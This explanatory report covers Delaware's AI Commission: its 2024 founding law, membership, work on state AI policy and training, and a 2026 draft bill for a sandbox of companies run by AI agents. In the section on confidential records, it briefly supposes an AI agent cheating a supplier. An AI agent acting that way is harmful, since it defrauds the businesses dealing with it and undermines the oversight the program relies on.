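# The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission and its plan to test AI agents in business

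## How Delaware created the Commission, and what the law asks of it

Delaware's legislature, the General Assembly, created the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission through House Bill 333, which became law on 17 July 2024. The Commission is an advisory body within the Department of Technology and Information (DTI), the agency in charge of the state's technology strategy, cybersecurity and digital services. It recommends policy on artificial intelligence (AI) to the General Assembly and to the state's chief information officer, who leads DTI, and it is supposed to find out where state agencies use generative AI. Department heads, legislators, academics and people from private companies hold most of its 23 voting seats.

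Generative AI means models, such as ChatGPT, that produce new text, images, audio, video or other content resembling the data they learned from. Since July 2025 the Commission has also worked on AI agents, which are programs that decide and act toward set goals without routine human supervision. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) describes an agent called Luna that manages stock, sets prices and hires staff at Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. A legislative resolution, HJR 7, told the Commission to help design a regulatory sandbox for such agents, which is a supervised, time-limited program in which approved firms may test a product while exempt from specified rules.

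State Representative Krista Griffith, a Democrat, announced House Bill 333 on 18 January 2024, before any of this later work was planned. In the Delaware House Democrats' press release *Griffith Bill Would Guide the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Delaware* (2024), she pointed to the past year's "explosion in the development and use of generative AI". She expected the technology to transform both government and business, and argued that the state had to recognize the risks and provide oversight. She proposed a commission of experts and policymakers to do this. Senator Stephanie Hansen, who led the bill in the Senate, added that AI had existed for decades but recent advances had led to uses most people could not have imagined a few years earlier.

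Griffith came to the subject through her work on the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act, which became law in September 2023. She had concluded that consumers did not understand how or where companies collected their data. AI systems depend heavily on such data, so she told Spotlight Delaware (2024) that getting a handle on AI was the next step. She was also worried about discrimination, and warned in Delaware Public Media's *Legislation filed to create Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2024) that algorithms could deepen existing divides through predictive policing or by creating barriers to loans, insurance and jobs.

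### House Bill 333

Fifteen of the bill's sixteen sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *DE HB333* (2024), but nobody in either chamber voted against it on the floor. The House Technology and Telecommunications Committee released it on 13 March 2024, with three members in favor and three voting "on its merits", which sends a bill to the full chamber without endorsing it. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 34 votes to 0, with seven members absent. The Senate added an amendment and passed the bill on 20 June by 18 to 0. The House then had to vote again, and it approved the final version on 25 June by 38 to 0. Governor John Carney signed the bill on 17 July, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Legislative Advisory #42* (2024).

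Legislators changed the Commission's membership but kept its five duties. The original text, Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 333* (2024), provided for 17 seats. Eight went to holders of particular offices, and the governor and the leaders of the two chambers would each appoint three more members. House Amendment 1 raised the total to 21 by adding four officeholders: the executive director of the Government Efficiency and Accountability Review Board, the State Election Commissioner, and the heads of the Department of Health and Social Services and the Department of Safety and Homeland Security. The original text had asked for private-sector appointees with experience in implementing AI. The amendment reworded this so that they could represent companies that develop AI as well as companies that use it, according to the bill log in DataGuidance's *Delaware* (2024).

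Senate Amendment 1 then added two legislators, bringing the total to 23 members. The original bill had seats for one senator and one representative, of any party. Under the final law, each chamber has one seat for its majority caucus and one for its minority caucus.

On 5 March 2024 the chair of the Governor's Advisory Council for Exceptional Citizens wrote to the General Assembly to support the bill and ask for a commissioner from the disability community who understood both AI and electronic accessibility (Fisher, 2024, *House Bill No. 333 Artificial Intelligence Commission*). Fisher argued that AI could greatly help people with disabilities live independently if its designers had inclusion in mind. Neither amendment to the bill created the seat.

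Some trackers of state legislation, including MultiState's *Delaware AI Policy Overview*, list 19 commissioners. The mistake seems to come from the act itself. In the copy in AGORA's database entry, *Delaware H 333 (Artificial Intelligence Commission)* (2024), the membership section gives a total of 19 members but lists 23 seats. Seventeen plus the Senate's two legislators makes 19, so whoever revised the total probably overlooked the four offices the House had added. The state's compiled law now correctly gives 23 voting members.

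### The five duties

A subchapter of the Delaware Code, *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission*, sets out the Commission's duties. The first is to make recommendations to the General Assembly and the chief information officer on "legislative and executive actions regarding AI in Delaware". This wording is broad enough to leave room for advice on private business as well as on the government's own use of AI, and so for the later proposals on companies run by AI agents.

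The Commission's second duty is to develop and recommend statewide processes, principles and guidelines for agencies that use AI. These are meant for the executive, legislative and judicial branches, a wider reach than a governor would normally have by instructing departments.

Third, the Commission is to encourage agencies to use AI to improve their services, where appropriate. Fourth, it is to examine, develop and recommend actions by all three branches to ensure that the use of AI in Delaware keeps citizens safe and does not violate anyone's rights. The same commissioners have to promote the technology and look out for its dangers, and the two tasks will sometimes conflict. Gregory Lane, then the chief information officer, leaned toward promotion when he told Spotlight Delaware he expected the Commission to set up "guardrails, as opposed to restrictions".

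The fifth duty, the most concrete, is to inventory all generative AI use in executive, legislative and judicial agencies and to identify "high risk areas" for using generative AI. The law defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Generative AI is a narrower class of models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content.

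Much of the AI that government uses comes under the Commission's other duties but, on a strict reading of the law, does not have to be in the inventory because it does not generate content. At the Commission's first meeting, an engineer from the state's Department of Transportation described software that forecasts traffic from five minutes to an hour ahead, so that staff can adjust the signals faster. Petrowich (2024), in *Delaware AI Commission hosts first meeting*, reported that the Commission planned to catalog efforts like this one, although the law does not strictly require it to. Nor does the law require it to catalog most of the systems that Griffith had worried about in January, such as those used to score loan applicants or decide where police patrol. An agency could use one of these systems and have nothing to report for the inventory.

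The law also does not define "high risk" or set a deadline for completing the inventory. The Commission's first annual report, which came five months after the law took effect, did not include an inventory.

### Powers and limits

The law lets the Commission make recommendations and take an inventory of agencies' use of AI, but not make rules for agencies or companies or penalize anyone. A recommendation has legal effect only if the General Assembly, the governor or another official with the necessary authority acts on it. The subchapter also doesn't require agencies to answer the Commission's questions. This matters most for the inventory, because agencies know best what they use. It is less of a problem in practice because the heads of several large departments are commissioners.

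The Commission is part of DTI, whose chief information officer receives its recommendations, supplies its staff and has a vote on the Commission. The chief information officer, the governor and the General Assembly can all refer further duties to it. The General Assembly did so in 2025 through HJR 7, which gave the Commission its work on AI agents.

Commissioners serve without pay, though the Commission may reimburse them for mileage and tolls. A quorum is a majority of the membership, or 12 of the 23 voting commissioners. Any official action, including a finding or a recommendation, needs a majority of those present, so as few as seven votes can adopt a recommendation. The Commission may write its own operating rules, and it must consider related plans and programs from other organizations with expertise in AI.

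By 31 December each year, the Commission must send a report to the governor, the leaders of both chambers and the legislature's research staff, who pass it on to the other members. The report covers the previous year's activities and the goals for the next, and it may include proposals for new laws or policies. The first, *Annual Report on the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission* (Griffith, 2024), was a three-page letter with no proposals.

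The whole subchapter expires on 17 July 2034, ten years after Carney signed it, unless the General Assembly extends it.

### Commissioners and officers

The 23 voting seats break down as follows.

| How the seat is filled | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| By office (the officeholder may send a designee) | 12 | Chief information officer; Attorney General; Secretary of State; secretaries of Labor, Education, Transportation, Health and Social Services, and Safety and Homeland Security; director of the Office of Management and Budget; Chief Justice of the Supreme Court; State Election Commissioner; executive director of the Government Efficiency and Accountability Review Board |
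| By the President Pro Tempore, who leads the Senate | 4 | An AI specialist from higher education; a private-sector representative with AI experience; one senator from each caucus |
| By the Speaker of the House | 4 | An AI specialist from higher education; a private-sector representative with AI experience; one representative from each caucus |
| By the governor | 3 | An AI specialist from higher education; a private-sector representative with AI experience; a lawyer with expertise in US and Delaware constitutional rights |

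The twelve officeholders are a majority of the Commission and could hold a valid meeting without any appointees. Appointees must live in Delaware. They serve terms of up to three years, which the person who appointed them can renew. They may lose their seats if they miss three meetings in a row without just cause.

The Commission first met on 24 July 2024 at DTI's offices in Dover, a week after the signing and ahead of the law's deadline of 1 August. Seven appointees were in place by then. Four were legislators: Griffith and Hansen for the Democratic majorities, and Representative Jeffrey Spiegelman and Senator Brian Pettyjohn for the Republican minorities. The others were Fatima Boukari of Delaware State University, Sunita Chandrasekaran of the University of Delaware and Richard Jester, an AI program manager at JPMorgan Chase. Carney filled the governor's three seats that fall with Patrick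 Callahan from the private sector, the attorney Margaret DiBianca, and Justina Thomas of Delaware Technical Community College. That made ten names for eleven appointed seats. In her year-end report, Griffith listed nobody for the second of the two private-sector seats that the legislative leaders fill.

At the first meeting, the commissioners elected Griffith as chair, Chandrasekaran as vice chair and Jester as secretary. The law provides only for a chair and a vice chair, so the Commission added the post of secretary itself.

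They also disagreed mildly about how often to meet. Jester wanted to meet every other month. According to Petrowich, Jester said that a new version of a model could come out between meetings and that a plan from one quarter might be irrelevant by the next. Griffith preferred quarterly meetings, with special sessions for urgent matters and subcommittees to share the work, and the Commission adopted this approach. It met four times in 2025, though six months passed between the January and July meetings.

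The officers appear to have stayed in place since. Griffith submitted the Delaware AI Commission's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025) in December 2025, and it still named Chandrasekaran as vice chair. The Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees* listed Griffith, Chandrasekaran and Jester in August 2026. The chief information officer has changed twice. Governor Matt Meyer, Carney's successor, announced Lane's resignation on 13 January 2026 in Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Announces Resignation of CIO Greg Lane* (2026). Jordan Schulties, DTI's chief administrative officer, became acting chief information officer the next day. Robert Osmond, previously the chief information officer of Virginia, was sworn in on 7 May 2026, according to the Delaware Department of Technology & Information's *Delaware CIO*.

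The General Assembly has amended the membership once. Under Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 16*, which Meyer approved on 13 May 2025, the chair appoints one high school student each year as a nonvoting member. The student must be in or about to enter tenth, eleventh or twelfth grade at a public or private school in Delaware, and the chair must give priority to someone with a demonstrated interest in AI. The bill's four sponsors were the legislators already on the Commission. The first student member was Aiden Gamble of Brandywine High School. The Commission's 2025 report gives the bill's number as 33, apparently by mistake; the official record of the signing, Delaware Office of the Governor's *Legislative Advisory #8* (2025), lists it as House Bill 16.

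## The Commission's work on AI in state government since July 2024

The Commission's clearest result inside state government is an online course on generative AI, which opened to state employees in March 2026. The Commission has also reviewed DTI's policy for employees who use the technology, and one of its subcommittees is studying whether Delaware could build its own AI model. The Commission's first two annual reports included no results from the inventory of generative AI that the law requires.

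### Meetings

More than 40 people attended the first meeting on 24 July 2024, according to Spotlight Delaware. Commissioners chose officers and a schedule, heard how agencies already used AI, and reviewed the tasks set out in the law. The topics they set for later meetings included training, guardrails and "safe spaces" for developing and testing uses of AI. The legislature asked for a sandbox a year later. Griffith told the audience that she wanted Delaware to become a national model in its approach to AI.

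At the Commission's second meeting, on 24 October 2024, commissioners discussed what the public and state employees needed to learn about AI, Griffith reported at the end of that year. They also discussed whether Delaware could feasibly develop an open-source model, one that other people could freely inspect and reuse. The state's Department of Justice updated them on the Personal Data Privacy Act. The Commission then approved two subcommittees, one for training and public education and the other to evaluate whether the state could build a customized model.

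In 2025 the Commission met on 24 January, 25 July, 24 October and 19 December. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the year's work by subcommittee and gives no decisions for individual meetings. The July meeting is the best documented because the trade publication Government Technology covered it. *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports that commissioners agreed to create a framework for testing AI agents. DTI also presented its generative AI policy at that meeting. More of the detailed work presumably happened in the subcommittees, including a third one for the sandbox. All three had meetings scheduled between 1 and 16 October 2025, according to the Commission's home page.

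The Commission scheduled four 90-minute meetings of its full membership for 2026, on 23 January, 24 April, 24 July and 23 October. In May its *Public Meetings* page listed no upcoming meetings, although the July and October dates were still ahead. It is unclear whether the Commission kept to those dates.

Spotlight Delaware also reported a June 2026 Commission meeting that was not on the schedule. It was probably a meeting of the sandbox subcommittee, because the discussion was about the draft bill on AI agents and the article elsewhere describes a June meeting of the committee led by Patrick Callahan, who chairs that subcommittee.

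### The policy on generative AI

Anthony Collins, DTI's director of enterprise architecture and solution integration, presented the department's Enterprise Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence at the July 2025 meeting. Employees had been calling DTI to ask what counted as acceptable use. Collins said they were using generative AI in their personal lives, and perhaps at work, without being sure of the rules.

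Government Technology's *Delaware Releases New State Policy for the Use of GenAI* describes different rules for public and enterprise tools. The policy sets out when employees may use public tools, which are consumer products such as ChatGPT, and prohibits using them with confidential data. Enterprise tools are ones the state contracts for, and they are designed and licensed to protect state data. They also connect to the system that controls which state services each employee can access.

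Before using an enterprise tool, an employee has to have the task approved, including by a data steward, the person responsible for the data involved. Collins said the aim was to make sure the right people understood both the risks and the benefits. The extra step makes sense if enterprise tools handle data that employees must keep out of public ones. However, it could tempt someone in a hurry to use ChatGPT instead, and the state would then be relying on that person to leave out anything confidential.

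The policy also prohibits tools that originated or are located outside the United States. Taken literally, this rules out products from France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, regardless of where the state's data would go.

Collins described the policy as "just enough governance" to guide people while leaving them free to experiment. Owen Lefkon, a commissioner from the attorney general's office, liked the balance between a statewide policy and flexibility for agencies. He said that in almost every employee review, staff asked to use AI in their jobs, and that he wanted them to use it with proper training.

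DTI developed this policy, although the law gives the Commission the job of developing and recommending guidelines for agencies. The annual report says the Commission reviewed the policy, but mentions no vote on it or changes to it.

### Training state employees

Collins told the July meeting that a subcommittee would next develop training to go with the policy. Lane chaired the subcommittee while he was chief information officer, and Schulties had taken over by August 2026. At that time, the Commission listed 12 members, including officials from the Departments of Labor, Education and Human Resources, a representative of JPMorgan Chase and staff from two local colleges.

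The course opened on 19 March 2026 on the Delaware Learning Center, the state's online learning platform. The Delaware Department of Human Resources' *Delaware Launches New Statewide AI Training for State Employees* (2026) credits the work of the Commission and its training subcommittee. The department coordinated the project and developed the course with InnovateUS, which provides free online training for public servants.

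The course, *Responsible AI for Public Professionals*, takes about an hour and 45 minutes, and employees can complete it at their own pace. Its three parts cover the state's generative AI policy, responsible use in government, and how to understand risks and build resilience when using AI.

Department spokesperson Ashley Blok told Government Technology that the department would assign the course to executive branch employees the day after the launch. An assignment limited to that branch would leave out legislative and court staff, whom the Commission's guidelines are also supposed to cover.

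The department did not say in its announcement how many employees it expected to train, and the number who have finished the course is not public. To judge whether the training worked, the state would need to know not just how many employees finished the course but whether they changed their behavior, for instance by no longer pasting confidential records into public chatbots.

Governor Meyer said at the launch that the state had to innovate "without any job losses". He was describing his own approach. The Commission made no recommendation on state jobs in either annual report.

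The subcommittee is also supposed to educate the public. The Delaware AI Commission lists a member from the state's Division of Libraries, which could be a good way to reach people, but the 2026 course is on a platform for state employees.

### The inventory

At the first meeting, commissioners planned to catalog agencies' existing uses of AI, according to Petrowich. The inventory was meant to help the Commission understand what it was giving advice about, but it is unclear what happened to this plan.

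Griffith wrote in the 2024 annual report that commissioners had reviewed the tasks assigned to them by law and would keep working on them in 2025. The 2025 report does not mention the inventory. Neither report describes a questionnaire for agencies, a count of tools or a list of high-risk areas. None of the Commission's three subcommittees has the inventory as a stated task. In March 2026 the Delaware Department of Human Resources still listed the inventory as one of the Commission's duties but gave no results.

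DTI or individual commissioners may have gathered information without publishing it, but a legislator reading the annual reports would not learn which agencies use generative AI, what they use it for, or which uses worry the Commission most. Without that inventory, it is also harder to know whether the policy and training address the right problems. For example, a short course may be enough if most employees use chatbots to draft routine letters, but an agency that uses generative AI to summarize evidence about a child's safety would need much closer supervision.

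DTI's approval process for enterprise tools could be a starting point, since it should leave a record of who wanted to use which tool and with what data. It would miss employees who use public tools on their own, and there may be quite a few of them, from what Collins said about the calls to DTI. The Commission would have to ask agencies about that use directly.

Mississippi has done something similar. Its inventory went to 98 state entities, including agencies, boards and commissions, according to the Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services' *2025 AI Inventory Report* (2025). Each filled in a standard form with details of its AI systems or uses. The shared format makes answers easier to compare, but a self-reported inventory can only include what agencies know about and are willing to disclose.

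The State of Maryland's *Maryland AI Use Cases* is an online list, arranged by agency, that names each system and describes what the agency intends to do with it. One is a chatbot to answer the public's questions about programs and the status of applications. Another is FirstTouchAI, which would automate reports of client interactions to reduce caseworkers' paperwork. A third use would let data officers build prototypes of their own applications with Google AI Studio.

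To identify high-risk areas, Delaware would need the kind of detail in Maryland's descriptions of intended uses. A product's risks are hard to judge from its name, because one employee might use a model to tidy up a memo while another uses the same model to write the official record of a family's dealings with the state. However, Maryland's descriptions don't show whether the systems work well or whether staff check the output.

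### A model built by the state

The AI models subcommittee is studying whether to create a model for Delawareans to use, mainly because it wants more control over data. An agency that uses a commercial model usually sends its questions and documents to a vendor's computers, and the subcommittee wants to reduce this reliance on vendors.

Cost is another reason. The Delaware AI Commission wrote in its 2025 report that the state should invest in transparent technology with tangible value "rather than opaque high cost subscriptions". The subcommittee also hopes a local model would suit Delaware's needs better, let people learn how such systems handle data, and provide the infrastructure for more customized models later.

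DTI's policy is instead based on the state buying tools from vendors and protecting its data through contracts, licenses and access controls. The case for a state model depends partly on whether these protections are good enough. If they are, the state would need to justify its own model by lower costs or better performance on local tasks.

"Building" a model could mean training a large one from scratch, which takes a great deal of data, computing power and specialist labor. It could also mean taking a model that its developer has released for others to use, adapting it to state documents, and running it on computers that the state controls. The second option would cost Delaware much less and still keep the data away from an outside AI vendor. However, the state would have to pay for the computers and for people to secure and update the system. The software would also become outdated quickly,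 and DTI's ban on foreign tools might narrow the choice of models.

The Delaware AI Commission listed 11 subcommittee members in August 2026, including Chandrasekaran as chair. Five came from the University of Delaware or Delaware State University. None was listed as representing DTI, which would be the obvious agency to run a statewide model.

The subcommittee has not published a finding on feasibility. In December 2025, 14 months after the Commission created it, the annual report still described it as "studying the possibility" of a model. The report does not give a budget, name a first use, or specify whether the plan is to train a new model or adapt an existing one. The claim that the model would save money on subscriptions is hard to assess without at least a rough budget and an estimate of how much agencies would use it.

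### Recommendations and legislation

Petrowich reported in July 2024 that the Commission's first recommendations were due by the end of that year. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 annual report contains a formal recommendation on AI safety, the workforce or agencies' adoption of AI. Most of the decisions in the reports and press coverage are about the Commission's own organization, such as its officers, schedule and subcommittees. However, Schulties said that the Commission's "recommendations and leadership" had guided DTI's work on training. This suggests that commissioners advised DTI, at least informally, but the annual reports do not describe that advice.

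The Commission's influence on legislation is easier to see in the work of its legislator members. According to Government Technology, Griffith was the primary sponsor of HJR 7, the 2025 resolution on the sandbox. All four legislators on the Commission sponsored the law that added a student member. The Commission's 2025 report mentions both measures as acts of the General Assembly, not as its own recommendations. By contrast, the sandbox subcommittee itself worked on the proposal for the bill on AI agents.

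Other AI bills seem to have come from elsewhere in the legislature. In the session that ended on 1 July 2026, lawmakers passed a bill setting expectations for AI in medical settings. A proposal to invest in AI and extended reality (which includes virtual reality) for public schools failed. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) covers both bills, but it discusses the Commission separately and does not suggest that the Commission proposed either one.

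## From the 2025 resolution to a draft bill for testing AI agents

The Commission's work on AI agents began with House Joint Resolution 7 (HJR 7), which Griffith introduced on 25 June 2025. Her co-sponsors were Hansen, Spiegelman, Pettyjohn and Representative Cyndie Romer, a Democrat and the only sponsor who was not a commissioner. The House amended the resolution and passed it 40–0 the next day, and the Senate passed it 21–0 on 30 June, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). Governor Meyer signed it on 23 July, as listed in the Delaware Governor's Office's *Legislative Advisory #20* (2025).

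Under HJR 7, the Commission was to design the sandbox with the Secretary of State and send its findings and recommendations to the governor and legislative leaders by 2 January 2026, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *DE HJR7* (2025). Creating the sandbox requires a separate law. In Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), Meyer's office announced that the Commission would also draft "comprehensive legislation" by January 2026, and listed health care, biotechnology, chemicals and financial services among the fields where companies might test AI. Spiegelman hoped that success with AI would lead the state to try sandboxes in other industries.

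### Why corporate governance came first

Griffith said at the Commission's meeting on 25 July 2025 that the framework could eventually serve many sectors, but that the state wanted to start with corporate governance, meaning how companies are run and who makes their decisions. She gave as the reason that so many companies have their legal home in Delaware. The state also has a financial stake in these companies. There are more than two million of them, and Spotlight Delaware puts their taxes and fees at over $2 billion a year, about a third of state revenue.

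Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, whose department registers these companies, told the meeting she thought an AI agent could already raise money or buy a company. She said it probably couldn't start a limited liability company (LLC), because Delaware's procedures include various "human touches". She asked whether the state should let an agent do this and what efficiencies companies would gain. Government Technology quoted her as saying that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer".

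### From the subcommittee to the draft bill

The Commission gave the work to its sandbox subcommittee, led by Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur. In August 2026 the Commission listed 15 members, including Griffith, Romer, Pettyjohn, Owen Lefkon of the attorney general's office and the head of a health care association. Another was Travis Laster, a vice chancellor (judge) of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes.

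The subcommittee was still at an early stage as the January deadline approached. In its annual report of 22 December 2025, the Delaware AI Commission wrote that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed her own group to study possible structures for a sandbox. The subcommittee planned to turn that group's ideas into draft legislation "in coming weeks". The Commission may have regarded the report as meeting the deadline, since it went to the governor and legislative leaders, but the report contains no findings or recommendations about the sandbox. No separate report under HJR 7 appears to be public.

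The draft bill is dated 2 June 2026, five months after the governor's target. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger. At a meeting that month, Callahan argued that the state could not wait, because the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He said nobody was clearly accountable when such transactions went wrong, which was "a problem for the ordinary Delawareans and counterparties" involved.

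Spotlight Delaware could not determine whether a large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. In April, the billionaire investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox initiative, but HJR 7 was already nine months old.

Romer said that the General Assembly would not consider the proposal until 2027. It was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and had not been introduced, according to Quinn. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, the state constitution requires a three-fifths majority of each chamber's members, or 25 votes in the House and 13 in the Senate. HJR 7 received far more votes than that, but those votes were only to study the idea.

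### Applying for a place

The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), has two main parts. Chapter 80 would set up the sandbox, and Chapter 81 would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a new type of company managed by an AI agent. Every sandbox participant would have to form an AIC and become its sole owner.

Only an entity organized under Delaware law, such as a corporation or an LLC, could apply, so an individual would have to form one first. Applicants would have to apply separately for each "innovation", which the draft defines as a novel use of an AI agent to conduct business for the benefit of a customer or the public "or otherwise".

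The application covers the following:

- what the agent would do, how this would benefit the public, and the risks to the public and to businesses dealing with the AIC
- a testing plan, with estimated dates for entering and leaving the market
- plans for closing the test on schedule, early by choice, or on the state's orders, including emergency measures to stop the agent
- convictions, civil judgments and regulatory actions involving the applicant or its key staff
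- proof that the applicant and the AIC would have enough capital
- every Delaware law, regulation or licensing requirement that the applicant wants the state to waive

The applicant must also swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent. The applicant agrees to open its records to audit, report adverse events promptly, and settle disputes over the AIC's transactions in the Court of Chancery. The state would charge a fee based on the cost of running the program.

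Nobody seems to know which rules companies will want waived. Allan Kyle, a member of the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that he couldn't predict them, and Callahan said the state would find out when companies applied. Companies could make a wide range of requests, but participants would remain subject to Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws and could still owe civil damages. Delaware also can't waive federal law.

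The Secretary of State or her designee, acting as Sandbox Administrator, would have 10 business days to check the application, consult the agencies concerned and make a recommendation. A new body, the Sandbox Committee, would then decide within 30 calendar days of the original filing. It could extend the deadline once on its own by up to 30 days, or agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60 days.

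The administrator must ask each agency whether it approves a waiver of the rules it administers or enforces, and a refusal is binding. If a company wanted an AI agent to sell insurance without a license, for example, the state's insurance regulator could prevent it.

However, the agency would have at most two weeks to consider something it may never have seen before. The draft doesn't specify what happens if the agency fails to answer in time, but silence may count as a refusal, because the Sandbox Committee is bound where an agency "does not approve" a waiver. No agency would seem to have a veto over waivers of laws that no regulator administers, such as a rule of contract law that only the courts apply, so the Sandbox Committee alone would decide on those.

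Before approving an application, the Sandbox Committee must find that it contains enough information to show that the applicant understands the innovation and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and end it while protecting the businesses on the other side. The draft sets no minimum standard for the agent itself, such as passing a safety evaluation, so the quality of the screening would depend mostly on the people doing it.

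### The Sandbox Committee

The Sandbox Committee would have ten voting seats:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 4 | Secretary of State, Attorney General, Chief Justice of the Supreme Court and chair of the Commission, or their designees |
| 2 | Delaware lawyers appointed by the governor |
| 2 | People with experience in developing or implementing AI, appointed by the governor |
| 2 | Anyone the Secretary of State appoints |

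Four legislators, one from each caucus in each chamber, would attend without a vote. Griffith, also a legislator, would have a vote as long as she chaired the Commission. This would give the Commission's chair a vote on binding decisions, which the Commission itself can't make.

Official action would need six votes. The governor appoints the Secretary of State, and together they would fill seven of the ten seats, including the Secretary's own. Their appointees would serve at their pleasure. Those seven members could admit a company even if the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the Commission's chair all voted against it, provided the relevant agencies had approved the waivers.

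The Secretary of State would have the most power of anyone in the program. She would recommend which companies to admit, chair the body that decides, and be able to issue emergency rules lasting 60 days. She also has a reason to want the program to succeed. She told the June meeting that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) raised a related objection. Patibanda-Sanchez had made the public case for the AIC in an article written with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is helping to develop the framework. Officials normally argue for programs they will run, but the concern is that she would also judge applicants and decide when a test had gone wrong, with few outsiders able to overrule her.

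### Running a test

Once the Sandbox Committee approves an application, the applicant forms its AIC and receives a registration number. It then has 24 months to complete the test.

Before dealing with a business, the AIC must disclose its owner's identity and contact details, its registration number, and the limits on its owner's liability. It must also explain that Delaware does not endorse the innovation and that the test is temporary, and give the expected end date and where to complain. A business that goes ahead after receiving this information accepts the Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes about the transaction, so a supplier in California would have to sue in Delaware even over a small unpaid bill.

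Under the draft, an innovation "may only be tested with a counterparty", which must be an entity. The definition of an entity excludes individuals, so an AIC apparently couldn't sell to consumers. It could sell an oven to a restaurant company, for instance, but not to someone refitting a kitchen at home or to a cook who runs a food cart without forming a company. A shop like Andon Market, whose agent sells to the public, would not qualify. The draft doesn't make clear whether an AIC could hire staff, since employees are also individuals.

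The restriction may be a deliberate safeguard, since companies are usually better able than consumers to check whom they are dealing with and to absorb a loss. But the draft also requires AICs to give counterparties the Attorney General's contact details for consumer protection complaints, which would be odd if no consumer could be a customer. Zeberkiewicz also described the AIC more broadly, telling Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." If the restriction stays, the sandbox would produce little evidence about how AI-run companies treat the ordinary Delawareans Callahan was worried about. Those residents could still be harmed indirectly, for example if an AIC leaked data obtained from another business.

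During the test, the administrator could inspect the participant's records, and the Sandbox Committee could require periodic reports. If the innovation failed early, the participant would have to report what it had done to prevent harm to counterparties. Participants would have to keep records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs in the ordinary course of business, for at least two years after leaving the program.

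The Sandbox Committee could also make agreements with other states, federal agencies or foreign regulators to let participants operate elsewhere. It could admit companies from those places to Delaware's program in return.

### Stopping a test

The administrator could suspend or remove a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. She would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law or was about to, had gone beyond the approved test, or was acting against public policy or the interests of the state or its residents. These grounds are broad, but she may need to act quickly because software can make thousands of transactions in a day.

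The participant could appeal to the Sandbox Committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. She would preside over an appeal against her own order unless she had delegated the original decision or chose to stand aside. The draft does not require her to withdraw.

A participant that notifies the administrator at least 30 days before its test period ends gets up to 60 days afterward to wind down, while one that doesn't must stop as soon as the period ends. Either way, it must fulfill any continuing duties to its customers or find someone else to do so. Chapter 80 provides no way to extend a successful test beyond 24 months. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into Delaware's permanent law if the tests go well, which would require the General Assembly to pass another bill.

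### A schedule that doesn't quite fit

The program would start six months after the bill became law, or sooner if the administrator published a notice. It would close 30 months after it started, so a company would need its registration number within the first six months to have time for a full 24-month test. Companies that heard about the program late would get a shorter test. A first application could easily take two of those six months, and the Sandbox Committee would have to write its application form and set its fee before anyone could apply.

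The final report has a worse problem, because it could be due after the Act expires. The Sandbox Committee must publish it within six months after the last participant's test period ends, but the whole Act expires 36 months after it becomes law. If the program started six months after enactment and at least one test ran until the program closed, the Act would expire on the day the last test ended. The report would be due six months later, when the committee no longer existed. Even if the program started on the day of enactment, the report would be due on the day the Act expired.

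Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) wrote in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the program's expiry would leave legislators "a full record for deciding how to legislate". Under the current dates, legislators might have to decide whether to extend the Act before the report was ready. The Sandbox Committee could publish interim reports but wouldn't have to. The two-year duty to keep records might also lapse early, because the Act could expire within months of the last test. Legislators could fix both problems by keeping the reporting and record-keeping provisions in force for a few years longer than the rest of the Act.

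### Confidential records and limits on appeals

Delaware's Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to see many government records. The draft bill would exempt any record of an applicant or participant that the administrator or the Sandbox Committee obtained through the program, including periodic reports on a test's progress. Committee members would have to keep these records confidential. Quinn wrote that the exemption raised questions about transparency and accountability.

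The drafters gave no reason for the new exemption in the bill or its synopsis. They may have wanted to reassure companies that competitors couldn't use a records request to study their software or business plans, but state law already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The exemption goes further and would cover, for example, a participant's account of how its agent had cheated a supplier.

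The certificate that creates each AIC would still be a public record, naming the company and its owner and describing its business. The Sandbox Committee's order listing the waived laws might also be public, since the committee would write it rather than obtain it from the applicant, but the draft doesn't require anyone to publish it. State and federal agencies, the State Auditor and grand juries could receive confidential records, but a journalist or a business deciding whether to deal with an AIC would have to rely on what the state or the company chose to release.

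The program's decisions would also be exempt from Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which sets procedures for state agencies and lets courts review what they do. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, decisions to admit, reject or remove a participant could be appealed to the Sandbox Committee but would not be "otherwise appealable". A rejected company couldn't ask a court to reconsider, and neither could a competitor that still had to obey a rule the state had waived for an AIC. Rules for the program would not need the usual public procedures either.

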